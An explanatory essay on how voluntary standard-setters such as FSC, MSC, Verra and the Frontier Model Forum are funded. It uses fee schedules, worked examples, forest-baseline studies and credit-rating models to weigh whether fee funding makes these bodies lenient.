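# How standard-setters are funded and whether it makes them lenient

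## Who pays standard-setters, and what they are paid for

Voluntary standards are rules that companies follow by choice, usually because customers, investors or trading partners want proof of good conduct that no government supplies. Non-profit bodies write many of them. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1994, sets rules for managing forests and handling their timber. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) covers wild-caught seafood. Verra, in Washington, runs the Verified Carbon Standard, under which a project can obtain and sell a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that it avoids or removes. These standard-setters get most of their money, directly or indirectly, from companies that want the certificate or label. The worry is that this funding makes them lenient, meaning that their rules, verdicts or enforcement are weaker than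 the standard's stated purpose requires.

Funding can create that pressure in different ways. Verra collects a levy on carbon credits, so its income grows when projects bring it more credits. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced AI models, identifies safety practices and supports the development of standards. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, fees from its member firms fund it. It certifies nobody and collects no levy. The Forum collects the same fees whether a safety document is demanding or not, provided no member leaves over it. But representatives of those firms make up the board that oversees the work.

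### Who does what

Several organisations share the work of certification. The standard-setter writes and owns the rules. An assessor checks whether a client meets them. Assessors are also called auditors, certification bodies or, at Verra, validation/verification bodies. An accreditor approves and supervises the assessors. For certified units that people trade, such as carbon credits, a registry records who owns each one. Once somebody has counted a credit against their own emissions, the registry retires it, which means taking it out of circulation.

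On paper, this keeps the standard-setter out of the certification decision. MSC's *Frequently Asked Questions* page presents the separation as a safeguard against conflicts of interest, since fisheries pay their auditors directly and MSC takes no money from fisheries or auditors.

One organisation often does several of these jobs. Verra writes the rules, reviews the assessors' work before it registers a project or issues credits, and runs the registry. Its 2024 tax filing, reproduced by the charity-data site Siviq, lists about $1.0m paid to a contractor, APX, for designing and maintaining that registry. Verra also does part of the accreditor's work by scoring its assessors on project reviews, observed audits, sanctions and feedback from accreditation, and it publishes results. FSC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2024 list an accreditor, Assurance Services International (ASI), as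 a wholly owned subsidiary. MSC has appointed ASI to oversee its own assessors and correctly describes it as external.

### The money behind one carbon project

Suppose a developer hands out efficient cookstoves and expects to claim 100,000 tonnes of avoided emissions. It opens a registry account, pays Verra to list the project, and hires an assessor to examine the design. Verra charges again to review the registration. Once the stoves have been in use for a while, the developer pays an assessor to verify the tonnes avoided and pays Verra to review that verification. Finally, it pays Verra an issuance levy on each unit certified. Under Verra's July fee schedule (Verra 2026), a new developer with this project would pay Verra about $32,000 by the time all its credits are issued, excluding account renewals, and $23,000 of that would be the levy. Whoever retires the credits pays another two cents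 on each.

The assessor also pays Verra an annual fee to work under its programmes, and must pay $10,000 to apply for reinstatement if Verra suspends it. So the developer's money reaches Verra both directly and through the assessor, which is supposed to check the developer independently.

A footnote in Verra's *Program Fee Schedule* complicates the claim that Verra earns more by issuing more credits. The levy depends on the tonnes a project claims, not the number Verra approves, so reviewers can cut a claim without reducing Verra's levy revenue. In Verra's own example, a project claims 100,000 tonnes and reviewers allow only 50,000 credits. The total levy stays at $23,000, and the charge per approved credit doubles. An earlier version of the schedule charged 20 cents per credit at issuance, so a cut at review would also have reduced Verra's revenue.

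Across many projects and several years, more credits still mean more income for the standard-setter. Developers pay the levy when they request issuance, so a project that never reaches that stage brings in no levy. A developer who expects harsh treatment can also claim fewer credits or take the project to a competing programme.

### The money behind one sawmill

A sawmill that wants to sell boards under the FSC label needs a chain-of-custody certificate, which attests that it keeps track of certified wood and does not pass off other wood as certified. The mill chooses a certification body and pays for the audit. It also bears FSC's annual administration fee, which FSC bills to the certification body. FSC calculates each body's bill from its certificate holders and invoices every quarter, adjusting for new certificates, terminations, withdrawals and transfers. FSC therefore bills less if the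 mill loses its certificate, but a drop in the mill's sales of labelled boards changes the bill only if the mill moves into a different fee class.

The certification body also pays ASI, which charges fixed prices or hourly rates for its services. ASI brought in $8.4m in 2024 from work on FSC's standard and others. FSC owns ASI, so the money stays in the group.

Most of those who pay FSC's annual fee are mills, printers and traders rather than forest owners. In its annual report for 2024, FSC counted 63,832 chain-of-custody certificates and 1,588 forest management certificates. The fee averages about $1,070 per certificate across both types, although large companies pay far more than small ones. An ordinary mill's fee makes little difference to FSC's budget, but its business may matter a good deal to the assessor that audits it.

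### Kinds of income

Levies and fees on certified clients are the most direct source of income. They include Verra's issuance levy, FSC's annual administration fee, and flat charges for reviewing an application. The levy and the annual fee differ in their fee base, the quantity on which the standard-setter calculates the charge. Verra's levy is based on tonnes, and FSC's fee on the number and size of certificate holders. The fee base largely determines the volume incentive, which is the extra income a standard-setter gains by certifying more.

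Brand owners and restaurants pay MSC a royalty on the fish they sell under its blue label, and the fishery pays MSC nothing. This puts some distance between MSC and the client under assessment, but MSC's income still depends on how much fish is certified. Its *Trustees’ Report and Consolidated Accounts* for the year to March 2025 describes certified fish entering the supply chain as the source of royalty income, and lists reliance on a single charging point for 90% of revenue as a major risk. When a fishery loses its certificate, its fish can no longer be sold under the label, and MSC loses the royalties. Royalties also depend on brand owners, who can buy certified fish and leave the label off.

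Member dues are periodic payments from organisations or individuals that belong to the standard-setter and usually vote in it. They make up a negligible share of FSC's income and all of the Frontier Model Forum's.

Donations and grants come from foundations, governments and companies. Contributions made up 36% of Verra's revenue in 2016 but had fallen to $5,000 by 2024, according to ProPublica's *Verra* page, which collects the organisation's US tax filings.

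Some laws require a whole industry to fund a standard-setter through a public levy. The United States has funded its accounting standard-setter this way since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A company cannot withhold the levy to punish a strict rule, though it can still lobby the legislature that imposed it.

The accounts of the three large certification schemes give the following picture.

| Body and year | Total income | Levies and fees on certified clients and assessors | Royalties and label licences | Member dues | Donations and grants | Other |
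|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSC, 2024 | $81.0m | $69.9m (86.3%) | none listed | $0.29m (0.4%) | $0.05m (0.1%) | $10.8m (13.3%), of which ASI $8.4m |
| Verra, 2024 | $27.8m | $26.6m (95.7%) | none | none | $0.005m (under 0.1%) | $1.2m (4.3%), from investments |
| MSC, year to March 2025 | £33.7m | none | £28.3m in royalties (83.7%) and £3.0m in annual fees (9.0%) | none | £0.25m (0.8%) | £2.2m (6.5%), mostly investments and trading |

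The Verra row combines levies with review fees, account fees and payments from assessors. The 2022 filing, as reproduced by the charity directory Give Freely, listed $27.7m from levies and $3.0m from project registration separately. Levies were about 85% of that year's revenue. The row may also be going out of date. Verra's revenue rose to $30.6m in 2025, according to the latest filing as recorded in Grantable's *Verra* profile, and Verra (2026) told stakeholders that development work, including grants, had become a meaningful contributor and would probably grow.

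Accounts can also leave out who originally provided the money. Rainforest Alliance's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* for 2024 covers the Dutch arm of a group that certifies farm products such as coffee and cocoa. Of that arm's €42.5m income, 84% came from elsewhere in the group, 9% from grants and donations, and 7% from fees. The 84% originally came from outside the group, but the Dutch accounts do not show whether a foundation or a coffee roaster supplied it.

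### Where leniency can enter

A standard can become lenient when people write its rules, assess a client against them, or decide what to do about a client that later breaks them. Different people do each of these jobs, and their financial interests differ.

Writing a standard affects every client at once. MSC published a new version of its fisheries standard in 2023, and its trustees now list many fisheries' adverse reaction among the charity's major risks. They are responding with derogations and targeted revisions, and most fisheries already in the programme have until November 2030 to adopt the updated text. This could be a sensible way to phase in hard requirements or a concession to the suppliers of labelled fish, and the income figures are compatible with either explanation.

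At FSC and MSC, the assessor decides whether each client meets the standard, and it wants that client's next contract. At Verra, the assessor gives an opinion on each project, which Verra's staff then review for a fee. Verra keeps the fee even if it rejects the project. When Verra sends a request back, the developer normally pays another review fee to try again, so Verra earns more from this small part of its fee schedule when it is stricter.

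Enforcement comes after a certificate has been issued. FSC and ASI ran ten integrity investigations in 2024, which led FSC to block companies and change some of its rules. Each company that FSC expels stops paying the annual fee. Verra, by contrast, has already collected the levy on the excess credits by the time it discovers over-crediting (issuing more credits than the tonnes a project avoided or removed). If it acts, it risks losing the project's future issuance and some of the confidence of buyers who hold the credits.

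Evidence about one of these points does not necessarily hold for the others. If an experiment showed that auditors are lenient with clients who choose and pay them, that would be a good reason to distrust a sawmill's audit. It would not show that FSC's rules are too weak, because no single mill has as much influence over FSC as it has over its auditor. Similarly, a comparison of written standards can rank them by stringency, meaning how much they require, but can still miss an assessor who passes everyone.

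### Paying is not the same as governing

Companies that fund a standard-setter do not always have a say in running it. At Verra they have no formal say. Its 2024 filing, as Siviq reproduces it, reports no members and 11 voting directors, all independent. On that form, "independent" concerns only a director's pay from Verra and certain dealings with it, so someone who makes a living elsewhere in the carbon market can qualify. MSC's board of up to nine trustees elects its own successors. Seafood industry representatives sit with conservationists and academics on a council that can advise the trustees but not overrule them.

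FSC separates paying from voting in another way. Its highest decision-making body is the General Assembly, which meets every three years. FSC has more than 1,200 members, both people and organisations, grouped into environmental, social and economic chambers. Members' dues supply 0.4% of revenue, while certificate holders supply 86% through an annual fee that gives them no vote. A certified company can apply to join the economic chamber, but it would be just one member of one of the three chambers.

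Only at the Frontier Model Forum do the two groups coincide. Its members pay for everything and their representatives sit on the board.

Paying a standard-setter and governing it are separate channels of influence, and a body can be exposed to one but not the other. A company that pays without governing can threaten to leave, and the more it pays in fees, the stronger the threat. A company that governs can weaken a document before publication without making any threat or leaving a trace in the accounts. The two problems therefore need different remedies. If Verra replaced its levy with a flat charge, its volume incentive would shrink but its board would stay the same. The Forum has no volume incentive to remove, and the same companies would still oversee it however it recalculated its fees.

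## The case that charging per certificate rewards volume

A standard-setter that charges for every unit it certifies loses income when a stricter rule reduces the number of units. Critics of the carbon market base their case against Verra and its competitors on this incentive. Danny Cullenward, a research fellow at American University, argued in Carbon Pulse's *Do offset registry revenue models offer perverse incentives to over-credit?* (2023) that per-credit fees encourage standard-setters to issue as many credits as possible and discourage them from restricting over-crediting.

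Cullenward did not think non-profit status removed the problem, calling it "a tax status, not proof of ethical behaviour". A non-profit can still spend extra income on salaries, new programmes and gaining market share. Carbon Pulse reported that Verra's net assets nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2021 as issuance surged. In 2021 levies brought Verra $37.5m, about 92% of its revenue.

In *Offsetting Accountability*, a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., Ostfeld (2025) extends the argument to developers and assessors, who likewise gain nothing by finding fewer credits. Developers can also propose methodologies, the rules for calculating the credits from a given type of project. The cookstove company C-Quest Capital helped develop one that Verra approved while C-Quest's former chief executive was on Verra's board. Ostfeld argues that standard-setters risk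 losing revenue and market share if they revise or reject a generous methodology, because they compete for developers.

Verra has since changed part of this system. Its July 2026 fee schedule reflects a new process in which Verra leads most work on carbon methodologies, and outsiders lead only some that were already under way. In its smaller programme for plastic waste, however, Verra still pays methodology writers a rebate of between 15 cents and $1.50 for each plastic credit issued under their rules, up to a cap of $100,000. The schedule lists no such rebate for carbon.

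MSC has faced a similar complaint about its royalties. A draft report leaked in 2016 from WWF, the conservation group that had helped to found MSC, argued that MSC had a conflict of interest because it earned more as more fish carried its label. MSC rejects the charge, citing its separation from the auditors' decisions and fees. That separation is a good answer to the suspicion that MSC sells individual verdicts, but a weaker one to the suspicion that its standard is lenient, because MSC writes the standard that determines how much fish can carry the label.

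### What a stricter rule costs

In the critics' simple model, a standard-setter's fee income is the fee per credit multiplied by the number of credits developers obtain. Stricter rules reduce that number, so the standard-setter loses one fee for each credit the rules prevent, whether that credit would have been worthless or sound.

Suppose a forest project can claim 1,000,000 tonnes under one of Verra's methodologies, but only 600,000 under a stricter version. At Verra's rate of 23 cents a tonne, the stricter version would cost Verra $92,000 in fees. The developer would lose $2m in sales if it sells credits at $5 each. The table compares this with two other possible outcomes.

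| What happens | Credits issued | Verra's levy income | Developer's sales at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verra approves the full claim under the old methodology | 1,000,000 | $230,000 | $5m |
| A stricter methodology lowers the claim | 600,000 | $138,000 | $3m |
| Verra's reviewers cut the claim | 600,000 | $230,000 | $3m |
| The developer moves to a competitor with looser rules | 1,000,000, by the competitor | $0 | $5m |

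The developer loses about 22 times as much as Verra under the stricter methodology. This ratio is the price of a credit divided by the fee, so at $20 a credit it would rise to 87. Most of the pressure for a generous result on a single project therefore comes from the developer. For Verra, $92,000 is about 0.3% of a year's income, which gives a reviewer little financial reason to approve a bad calculation. The developer has $2m at stake in the choice of assumptions and assessor and in the wording of the methodology.

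Verra's incentive also depends on how the number of credits is reduced. If Verra's own reviewers cut the number, it still collects the full levy and loses only some smaller charges, such as retirement fees. Verra explains in its answers to developers' questions that a developer adopting an updated methodology calculates its claim under the new rules, so a stricter methodology reduces both the claim and the levy. The levy should also fall when an assessor persuades a developer to lower its figure before sending the request to Verra.

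When Verra announced the change to charging on claims in 2024, it said it wanted to encourage accurate and well-documented requests. The charge penalises exaggeration only slightly. A developer that inflates its claim by 400,000 tonnes pays an extra $92,000, even if reviewers reject the whole excess. If the inflated claim succeeds, the developer gains $2m in sales. On these figures alone, exaggerating is profitable on average whenever the chance of success is above about 5%.

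Verra has far more money at stake in a rule that affects the whole market than in a single project. Ostfeld puts its issuance fees for 2023 at $23m, nearly 80% of revenue. If stricter rules had reduced all claims by 40%, Verra would have lost about $9.2m, or nearly a third of its revenue that year. This gives the people who approve methodologies a much stronger volume incentive than those who review projects. Its effects are most likely to appear in how Verra writes and revises its rules, especially in how long it leaves a generous rule in place.

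The model assumes the fee stays the same. Verra could make up for a 40% fall in claims by raising its levy from 23 cents to about 38 cents a tonne. For a developer selling at $5 a tonne, the increase would be 3% of the price. A standard-setter without competitors could easily protect its income this way, but one with competitors would be raising its price while giving developers fewer credits.

Verra's income from levies fell by about as much as in the example, from $37.5m in 2021 to about $23m in 2023, although the 2021 figure includes levies from some smaller programmes. Lenient rules may have contributed to the fall. Ostfeld reports that the value of transactions in the voluntary carbon market fell by 61% between 2022 and 2023, and that analysts blamed reports of worthless credits and buyers waiting for new guidance on quality. Over-crediting can therefore cost a standard-setter money,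 but the loss may come years after the income from the extra credits.

### What each charge rewards

What a standard-setter charges for affects which kinds of strictness are expensive. The table below takes its rate from Verra's fee schedule of 27 July 2026, though Verra published a later version, 1.2, on 14 September.

Gold Standard, the second-largest carbon standard-setter, lets developers either pay 25 cents in cash per credit or hand over 2% of the credits issued. The American Carbon Registry charges nothing at issuance but collects 30 cents when a credit becomes available for transfer or retirement (ACR 2026).

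| Charge | Fee base | What raises income | When strictness lowers income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verra's levy | $0.23 per tonne claimed | Larger claims | When stricter rules lower claims, but not when Verra's reviewers cut them |
| Gold Standard, cash | $0.25 per credit issued | More credits | Whenever fewer credits are issued |
| Gold Standard, share of proceeds | 2% of credits issued | More credits or a higher price | When volume falls by more than the price rises |
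| ACR's activation fee | $0.30 per credit activated | More credits entering use | When fewer credits reach activation |
| MSC's royalty | Sales of labelled fish | More labelled fish sold | When fisheries lose certificates and brands cannot find other certified fish |
| FSC's annual fee | Turnover for mills and traders, area for forests | More or larger certified companies | When companies give up or lose their certificates |

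Of these charges, only Gold Standard's share of proceeds gives a carbon standard-setter a direct stake in the price of credits. If stricter rules made buyers willing to pay twice as much, Gold Standard could issue 40% fewer credits and still earn more from its share. Developers are likely to limit this effect by choosing the cheaper way to pay, in credits or in cash. Two per cent of a credit is worth 25 cents when the credit sells for $12.50. Below that price, handing over credits is cheaper, so Gold Standard would tend to receive shares of the cheapest credits and cash for the most expensive.

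FSC's fee, by contrast, does not depend on how much certified wood a company handles. If a new rule cut every mill's supply of certified wood by 40% but left the certificate worth having, FSC would lose almost nothing. If the rule instead drove out companies that pay 40% of its fees, FSC would lose about $28m a year at 2024 levels, more than a third of its income. FSC can therefore make its rules more demanding with little loss of income until companies start to leave.

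MSC's position is between the two. A supermarket that loses one certified supplier may be able to switch to another, in which case MSC keeps the royalty. MSC risks losing more from a rule that removes most of the certified supply of a popular species, such as cod or tuna.

Some charges rise with the size of a claim but do not depend on approval. In a pilot scheme set to run through September 2026, Verra sold developers an earlier place in the review queue. It charged $10,000 for claims below 100,000 tonnes, $25,000 for claims up to 300,000 tonnes and $50,000 for larger ones. The review procedure stayed the same, and Verra did not promise approval. Such a fee gives Verra no direct reason to approve a weak project, but it does make large claims more valuable to Verra.

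Changes to Verra's rates have also strengthened the incentive. According to a fee comparison Carbon Pulse published in March 2023, Verra then charged 14 cents a credit for volumes between about 10,000 and 1m, and its lowest rate, 2.5 cents, for those above 10m. The cut from 1,000,000 to 600,000 credits would have cost Verra $56,000 at the time, compared with $92,000 now.

### Shopping for a standard-setter

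The last row of the worked example, in which the developer leaves, costs Verra the most. A developer's threat to leave is more credible when there are many other registries to choose from. By 2023 the analysis firm AlliedOffsets was tracking 17 carbon registries. But Verra still accounted for about 72% of all credits ever issued in the voluntary market, so a developer that left would also have given up the best-known label.

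*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how people who need an endorsement to win over buyers, from writers of articles to sponsors of technical standards, choose a certifier. In the model, the sponsor first picks a certifier, and certifiers differ in how much they care about the sponsor's interests compared with quality for users. The certifier then examines the product and decides whether to endorse it. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it, taking into account how sympathetic the certifier is to the sponsor.

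A sponsor does best with the most lenient certifier that users will still believe, because users would ignore one that endorsed everything. Suppose users think a product's value to them is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +6. If a certifier endorses every product above −6, the endorsed products are worth 0 on average, which is just enough for users to accept them. The sponsor has no reason to choose a stricter certifier, even though many endorsed products do harm. If users are more sceptical and expect a value between −10 and +2, the certifier must reject everything below −2 to keep the average at 0. The less users trust a product to begin with, the stricter its certifier must be.

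Some evidence for this pattern comes from bodies that set technology standards. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) reports that the bodies most oriented towards sponsors required fewer concessions from them. Better standards also tended to go to bodies friendlier to sponsors, as the model predicts. These concessions involve matters such as technology licensing terms, so the results do not transfer directly to certifying carbon credits or fish.

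Lerner and Tirole find that sponsors with a limited range of certifiers to choose from must concede more to users than they would like, which supports the critics in one respect. But their model does not imply that choice is generally harmful. For mildly attractive standards, regulation cannot improve on what sponsors choose, and for attractive ones, partial regulation makes society worse off.

These results depend on users who know how lenient each certifier is and care about quality. Carbon buyers often lack both the knowledge and the concern. Ostfeld notes that they struggle to find out where credits came from and how good they are, and a company that wants a cheap way to support a climate claim may prefer not to ask. If buyers pay the same for credits from strict and lenient standard-setters, the developer can choose whichever standard-setter offers the most credits. A standard-setter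 that tightens its rules alone then risks losing the entire $230,000 from the project in the example, so the developer's $2m stake affects the standard-setter too.

### One forest, several baselines

Ostfeld supports the argument about competition by saying that one study found the same forest project could produce up to 14 times more credits depending on the methodology. The study's actual finding, in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024), is slightly different.

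West and colleagues studied projects that earn credits by preventing deforestation, often called REDD+ projects. A project's credits depend on its baseline, a forecast of how much forest would have disappeared without the project. The higher the baseline, the more credits the project can claim for the trees that remain. The researchers took four projects that had each used a different methodology and built seven alternative baselines for each by applying all four methodologies with different permitted options.

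| Project and end of period | Lowest alternative baseline | Highest alternative baseline | Highest divided by lowest | Project's official baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2018 | 363 ha | 8,713 ha | 24.0 | 4,547 ha |
| Peru, 2017 | 3,092 ha | 77,943 ha | 25.2 | 26,528 ha |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2020 | 11,271 ha | 60,512 ha | 5.4 | 66,896 ha (estimated) |
| Colombia, 2020 | 931 ha | 3,166 ha | 3.4 | 8,735 ha |

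The figure of 14 is the average of the four ratios, the highest of which is about 25. It is based on hectares of expected deforestation rather than credits. Of the 28 alternative baselines, 23 were lower than the official one. In Colombia and the Congo, the developers' official baselines were higher than all of the researchers' alternatives.

All four methodologies belonged to Verra, so the comparison shows how much choice developers had without leaving Verra. It does not show them moving between competing standard-setters in search of easier rules. Some of the largest differences arose within a single methodology. Two of the four methodologies require a map of the areas most at risk of deforestation, and developers can use various algorithms to draw it. Under the same methodology, one algorithm gave a baseline of 8,713 hectares for the Brazilian project's first five years and another gave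 320.

A standard-setter that approves several methodologies and lets developers choose will tend to receive larger claims than one that requires the most cautious methodology. It can therefore collect more in levies without approving any false calculations. This problem is different from competition, but it fits the volume model.

West and colleagues also describe how a rule on the accuracy of risk maps became weaker. Early versions of two methodologies required the maps to score at least 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the landscape, and one stated that projects falling short were ineligible. Later versions replaced these thresholds with a much lower one. All nine projects in one review had passed validation, although the highest score was 11.7% and three projects scored below 1%.

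This is what the critics' model predicts, since enforcing the old rule would have removed the projects and their levies. An innocent explanation is also possible, because high scores are uncommon in land-use research and the original thresholds may have been unrealistic. But a standard-setter that discovers nobody can forecast deforestation accurately could also decide not to issue credits based on such forecasts, and Verra continued to issue them.

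Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that has criticised the offset market, paid for the study as part of a larger assessment of forest credits. The researchers published their assumptions and the results of every alternative baseline, which makes the calculations easier to challenge. In November 2023 Verra released a replacement methodology that removes much of the developers' freedom by having independent contractors draw the risk maps for whole regions.

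### Whether fees or baselines are to blame

Franck Gbaguidi, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Carbon Pulse that fees per credit did not in themselves cause over-crediting. Gbaguidi blamed unreasonable baselines, a lack of common methodologies across the market, and too little review of the methodologies in use. Gold Standard saw no evidence that its fees encouraged over-crediting, and ACR's operator denied that such fees were to blame.

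Later research confirms that baselines are a large part of the problem. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 forest projects that used Verra's older methodologies. The evaluations compared each project with what happened in similar forest outside it, instead of with a forecast. Of the 44 projects, 36 had slowed deforestation, but together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the comparisons justified.

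For 17 projects with enough data, Swinfield and colleagues estimated how much each source of error had contributed to the excess. Perhaps 57% arose because developers had based their forecasts on reference areas that were easier to reach and less forested than the projects, and so more exposed to clearing. The forecasting models accounted for roughly 78%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the projects' own satellite maps seem to have detected less deforestation than independent maps did, which partly offset the other errors. The researchers stress that these estimates are very uncertain.

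Gbaguidi is right about where the excess credits came from, but this does not clear the people who chose or approved the baselines. Honest mistakes in a difficult forecast should produce too few credits about as often as too many. Over-crediting was statistically significant in 32 of the 42 projects that could be tested, while only three of all 44 appeared to have claimed too few credits. More credible methods were already available. In a comparison covering four projects, one of Verra's four methodologies gave results not significantly different from the independent estimates. Swinfield and colleagues conclude that flexible rules contributed to over-crediting, and note that both developers and certification bodies had a financial interest in more credits.

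The evidence points to developers more clearly than to the levy. A developer's wish to sell more credits is enough to explain why baselines erred in one direction, as at Kariba in Zimbabwe, where the forecast rose from 52m tonnes to 197m. Most of the excess came from a few projects with the largest volumes of credits, and without the nine biggest issuers the ratio falls from 10.7 to about 4. The levy explains this pattern rather poorly, because the largest volumes earned Verra the least per credit under its 2023 scale of charges.

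California's air regulator writes its own rules for the forest credits that companies can use in the state's emissions-trading scheme, and it does not depend on a levy on each credit. Researchers found substantial over-crediting there too, according to Carbon Pulse. California is an imperfect comparison because two fee-funded registries, ACR and the Climate Action Reserve, still help to administer the projects, but it shows that rules can be too generous even when the body that writes them does not collect a levy on each credit.

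A reasonable rule can also fail because compliance is poorly checked. Ostfeld quotes researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who attributed the worst over-crediting under Verra's older forest methodologies more to poor implementation by developers and poor verification by auditors than to the written requirements. If so, the most damaging payment may be the one from the developer to its auditor, which would remain even if Verra changed how it collects its own money.

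Cullenward's position is closer to Gbaguidi's than the dispute over fees suggests. In the same Carbon Pulse article, Cullenward described methodologies and revenue models as symptoms of broader quality problems, not root causes, and gave more weight to the lack of effective regulation and enforcement. Cullenward still thought the fees mattered, because the developers who stood to gain were writing the rules and the bodies overseeing them were paid for every credit. Developers already had an interest in generous rules, and a levy of a few cents meant that the organisation best placed to resist those rules would lose money by doing so.

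## The case that fee-funded bodies can stay strict

A levy gives a standard-setter a reason to want more credits, but it also pays for the reviewers who reject bad ones. When Carbon Pulse put the critics' argument to the main carbon standard-setters in 2023, the three that replied all defended charging per credit. David Antonioli, then Verra's chief executive, said Verra had not considered switching but would do so if somebody offered to fund it every year for many years. In the meantime, he said, it had to "keep the lights on" and hire good people. Jamie Ballantyne of Gold Standard said no philanthropist, government or company would pay for such work.

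Verra now receives almost no donations, so this description of it is fair. It explains why Verra charges developers, but not why it would have to charge them per credit. In 2024 Verra began charging on tonnes claimed instead of credits issued, without needing a new funder.

Ballantyne also argued that a levy per unit is the standard way to pay for certifying commodities. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a carbon standard-setter's own rules determine how many units exist, while a body that certifies coffee does not decide how many sacks a farm has filled. Peter Riggs, of the climate justice group Pivot Point, told Carbon Pulse there was a basic problem "if your payment depends on something that requires your own assessment".

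Mary Grady, whose organisation runs the American Carbon Registry (ACR), knew of no other funding model that the market would accept, and doubted that any alternative would avoid similar criticism. She was right that every fee creates an incentive. A flat fee per project would reward a standard-setter for registering many small projects, and an hourly fee would reward slow reviews. But these incentives are not equally harmful, since a slow review does not put worthless credits on the market.

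The registries also said that people with no stake in the fees approve the rules. At Gold Standard, an unpaid technical committee approves methodologies. ACR sends its methodologies to scientists for blind peer review. This protects against leniency, because an unpaid committee member or an anonymous reviewer earns nothing from a generous methodology. It works best for new rules, because a committee that only considers the proposals it receives cannot stop a standard-setter from leaving an old, generous methodology in place.

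Grady also points out that ACR collects no activation fee on the credits it deducts for uncertainty, leakage (emissions that a project pushes elsewhere) or its buffer pool, a reserve against carbon that later escapes. ACR therefore does not profit from credits that developers cannot sell. But it loses income whenever it makes those deductions larger, so the point helps the critics more than the defence.

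### What a good name is worth

The most persuasive defence is that strictness is in a standard-setter's own financial interest. Companies pay for a label because their customers trust it, and FSC's accounts list "maintenance of its reputation" among the services that the annual administration fee pays for. If buyers learn that a label covers badly managed forests or empty credits, they will stop paying extra for it. Companies will then stop seeking certification, and the standard-setter will lose its fees. Franck Gbaguidi, the Eurasia Group analyst, expected this threat to push many registries towards better credits, "because their very existence is at stake".

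A standard-setter that cared only about money would weigh the extra income from a year of leniency against the future income it would lose if that leniency came to light, multiplied by the chance of that happening. Leniency would pay only if the extra income were larger than the expected loss.

Suppose a standard-setter earns $25m a year and could earn another $2m by keeping a generous methodology. Each lenient year carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost it $10m a year for five years, or $50m. The expected loss from a lenient year is therefore $5m, against a gain of $2m, so strictness is better by $3m even for a body that doesn't care about the climate. The table changes one quantity at a time.

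| Situation | Extra income from leniency | Chance of exposure | Income lost if exposed | Expected loss | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2m | 10% | $50m | $5m | Strictness |
| A boom brings in many more projects | $6m | 10% | $50m | $5m | Leniency |
| Outsiders seldom check | $2m | 3% | $50m | $1.5m | Leniency |
| Most buyers do not mind | $2m | 10% | $15m | $1.5m | Leniency |
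| Exposure comes ten years later | $2m | 10% | $50m, worth $19m today | $1.9m | Leniency |

The answer changes if the extra income rises above $5m, the chance of exposure falls below 4%, or the income at risk falls below $20m. The last row assumes the standard-setter values money 10% less for each year it has to wait.

Outsiders can keep a fee-funded body strict by making exposure more likely. In the same calculation, if journalists and scientists with satellite data raised the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected loss would be $10m, and leniency would not be profitable even in the boom.

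The example also assumes a clean record. Concern for reputation is better at keeping a strict body strict than at reforming a lenient one, because a standard-setter with years of doubtful credits in circulation may face a scandal whatever it does now. Suppose its chance of exposure this year is 8% if it is strict and 10% if it is lenient. Leniency then adds only two percentage points, or $1m of expected loss, so the extra $2m is worth taking.

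### When reputation is not enough

Economists have studied this problem most closely in credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. The borrower or bank that sells the debt usually pays for the rating. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed, although they too said their business depended on their reputation.

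Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model an agency that examines an investment and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is good or bad. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish it. No issuer pays for a bad rating. An agency with a bad signal can therefore report honestly and earn nothing, or inflate the rating and collect a fee. If the investment later defaults, investors recognise the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency inflates the rating when

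fee > e × p × ρ

where e is the accuracy of the signal, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ (rho) is the value of the agency's future profits. If the signal is 90% accurate, half of bad investments default and future profits are worth $10m, the agency will inflate for any fee above $4.5m.

The fee a rating agency can charge depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. Suppose an issuer could make $25m without a rating, and $36m with a good one if every investor believed it. Sophisticated investors see through an inflated rating and refuse to pay the higher price. If 80% of investors are trusting, the issuer makes $28.8m with an inflated rating, so the rating is worth $3.8m to the issuer, which is too little to tempt the agency. If 90% are trusting, the rating is worth $7.4m, and the agency inflates it.

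Carbon buyers who cannot judge a credit's quality resemble the trusting investors in the model. Buyers who only want a cheap climate claim may keep buying after a scandal, which weakens the discipline on standard-setters. The model does not account for this.

Reputation also does least to keep rating agencies strict in a boom. Bolton and colleagues argue that more investors trust ratings in a boom and fewer investments fail, so inflating a rating is more profitable and harder to catch. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2010) lets reputation develop over time and also finds that ratings are less accurate in booms than in recessions. The effect is stronger when booms tend to be followed by recessions, presumably because an agency that expects a recession has less future income to protect. A carbon standard-setter is in a similar position when issuance surges,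 as it did before 2021.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) presents a model in which reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products bring in most of the money, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it always inflates its ratings. It can spend years earning trust with accurate ratings and then use that trust to sell inflated ones, so a long clean record is weaker evidence of future strictness than it appears.

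Verra fits the description of a concentrated business fairly well, since levies have made up about 80% to 92% of its revenue in recent years. Carbon credits also count as complex products because buyers cannot easily check them. FSC gets 86% of its income from one fee, but that fee covers many kinds of forest and wood products in many countries. A scandal over tropical timber could put its income from European paper mills at risk, and that risk gives FSC some of the protection against leniency that Mathis and colleagues describe.

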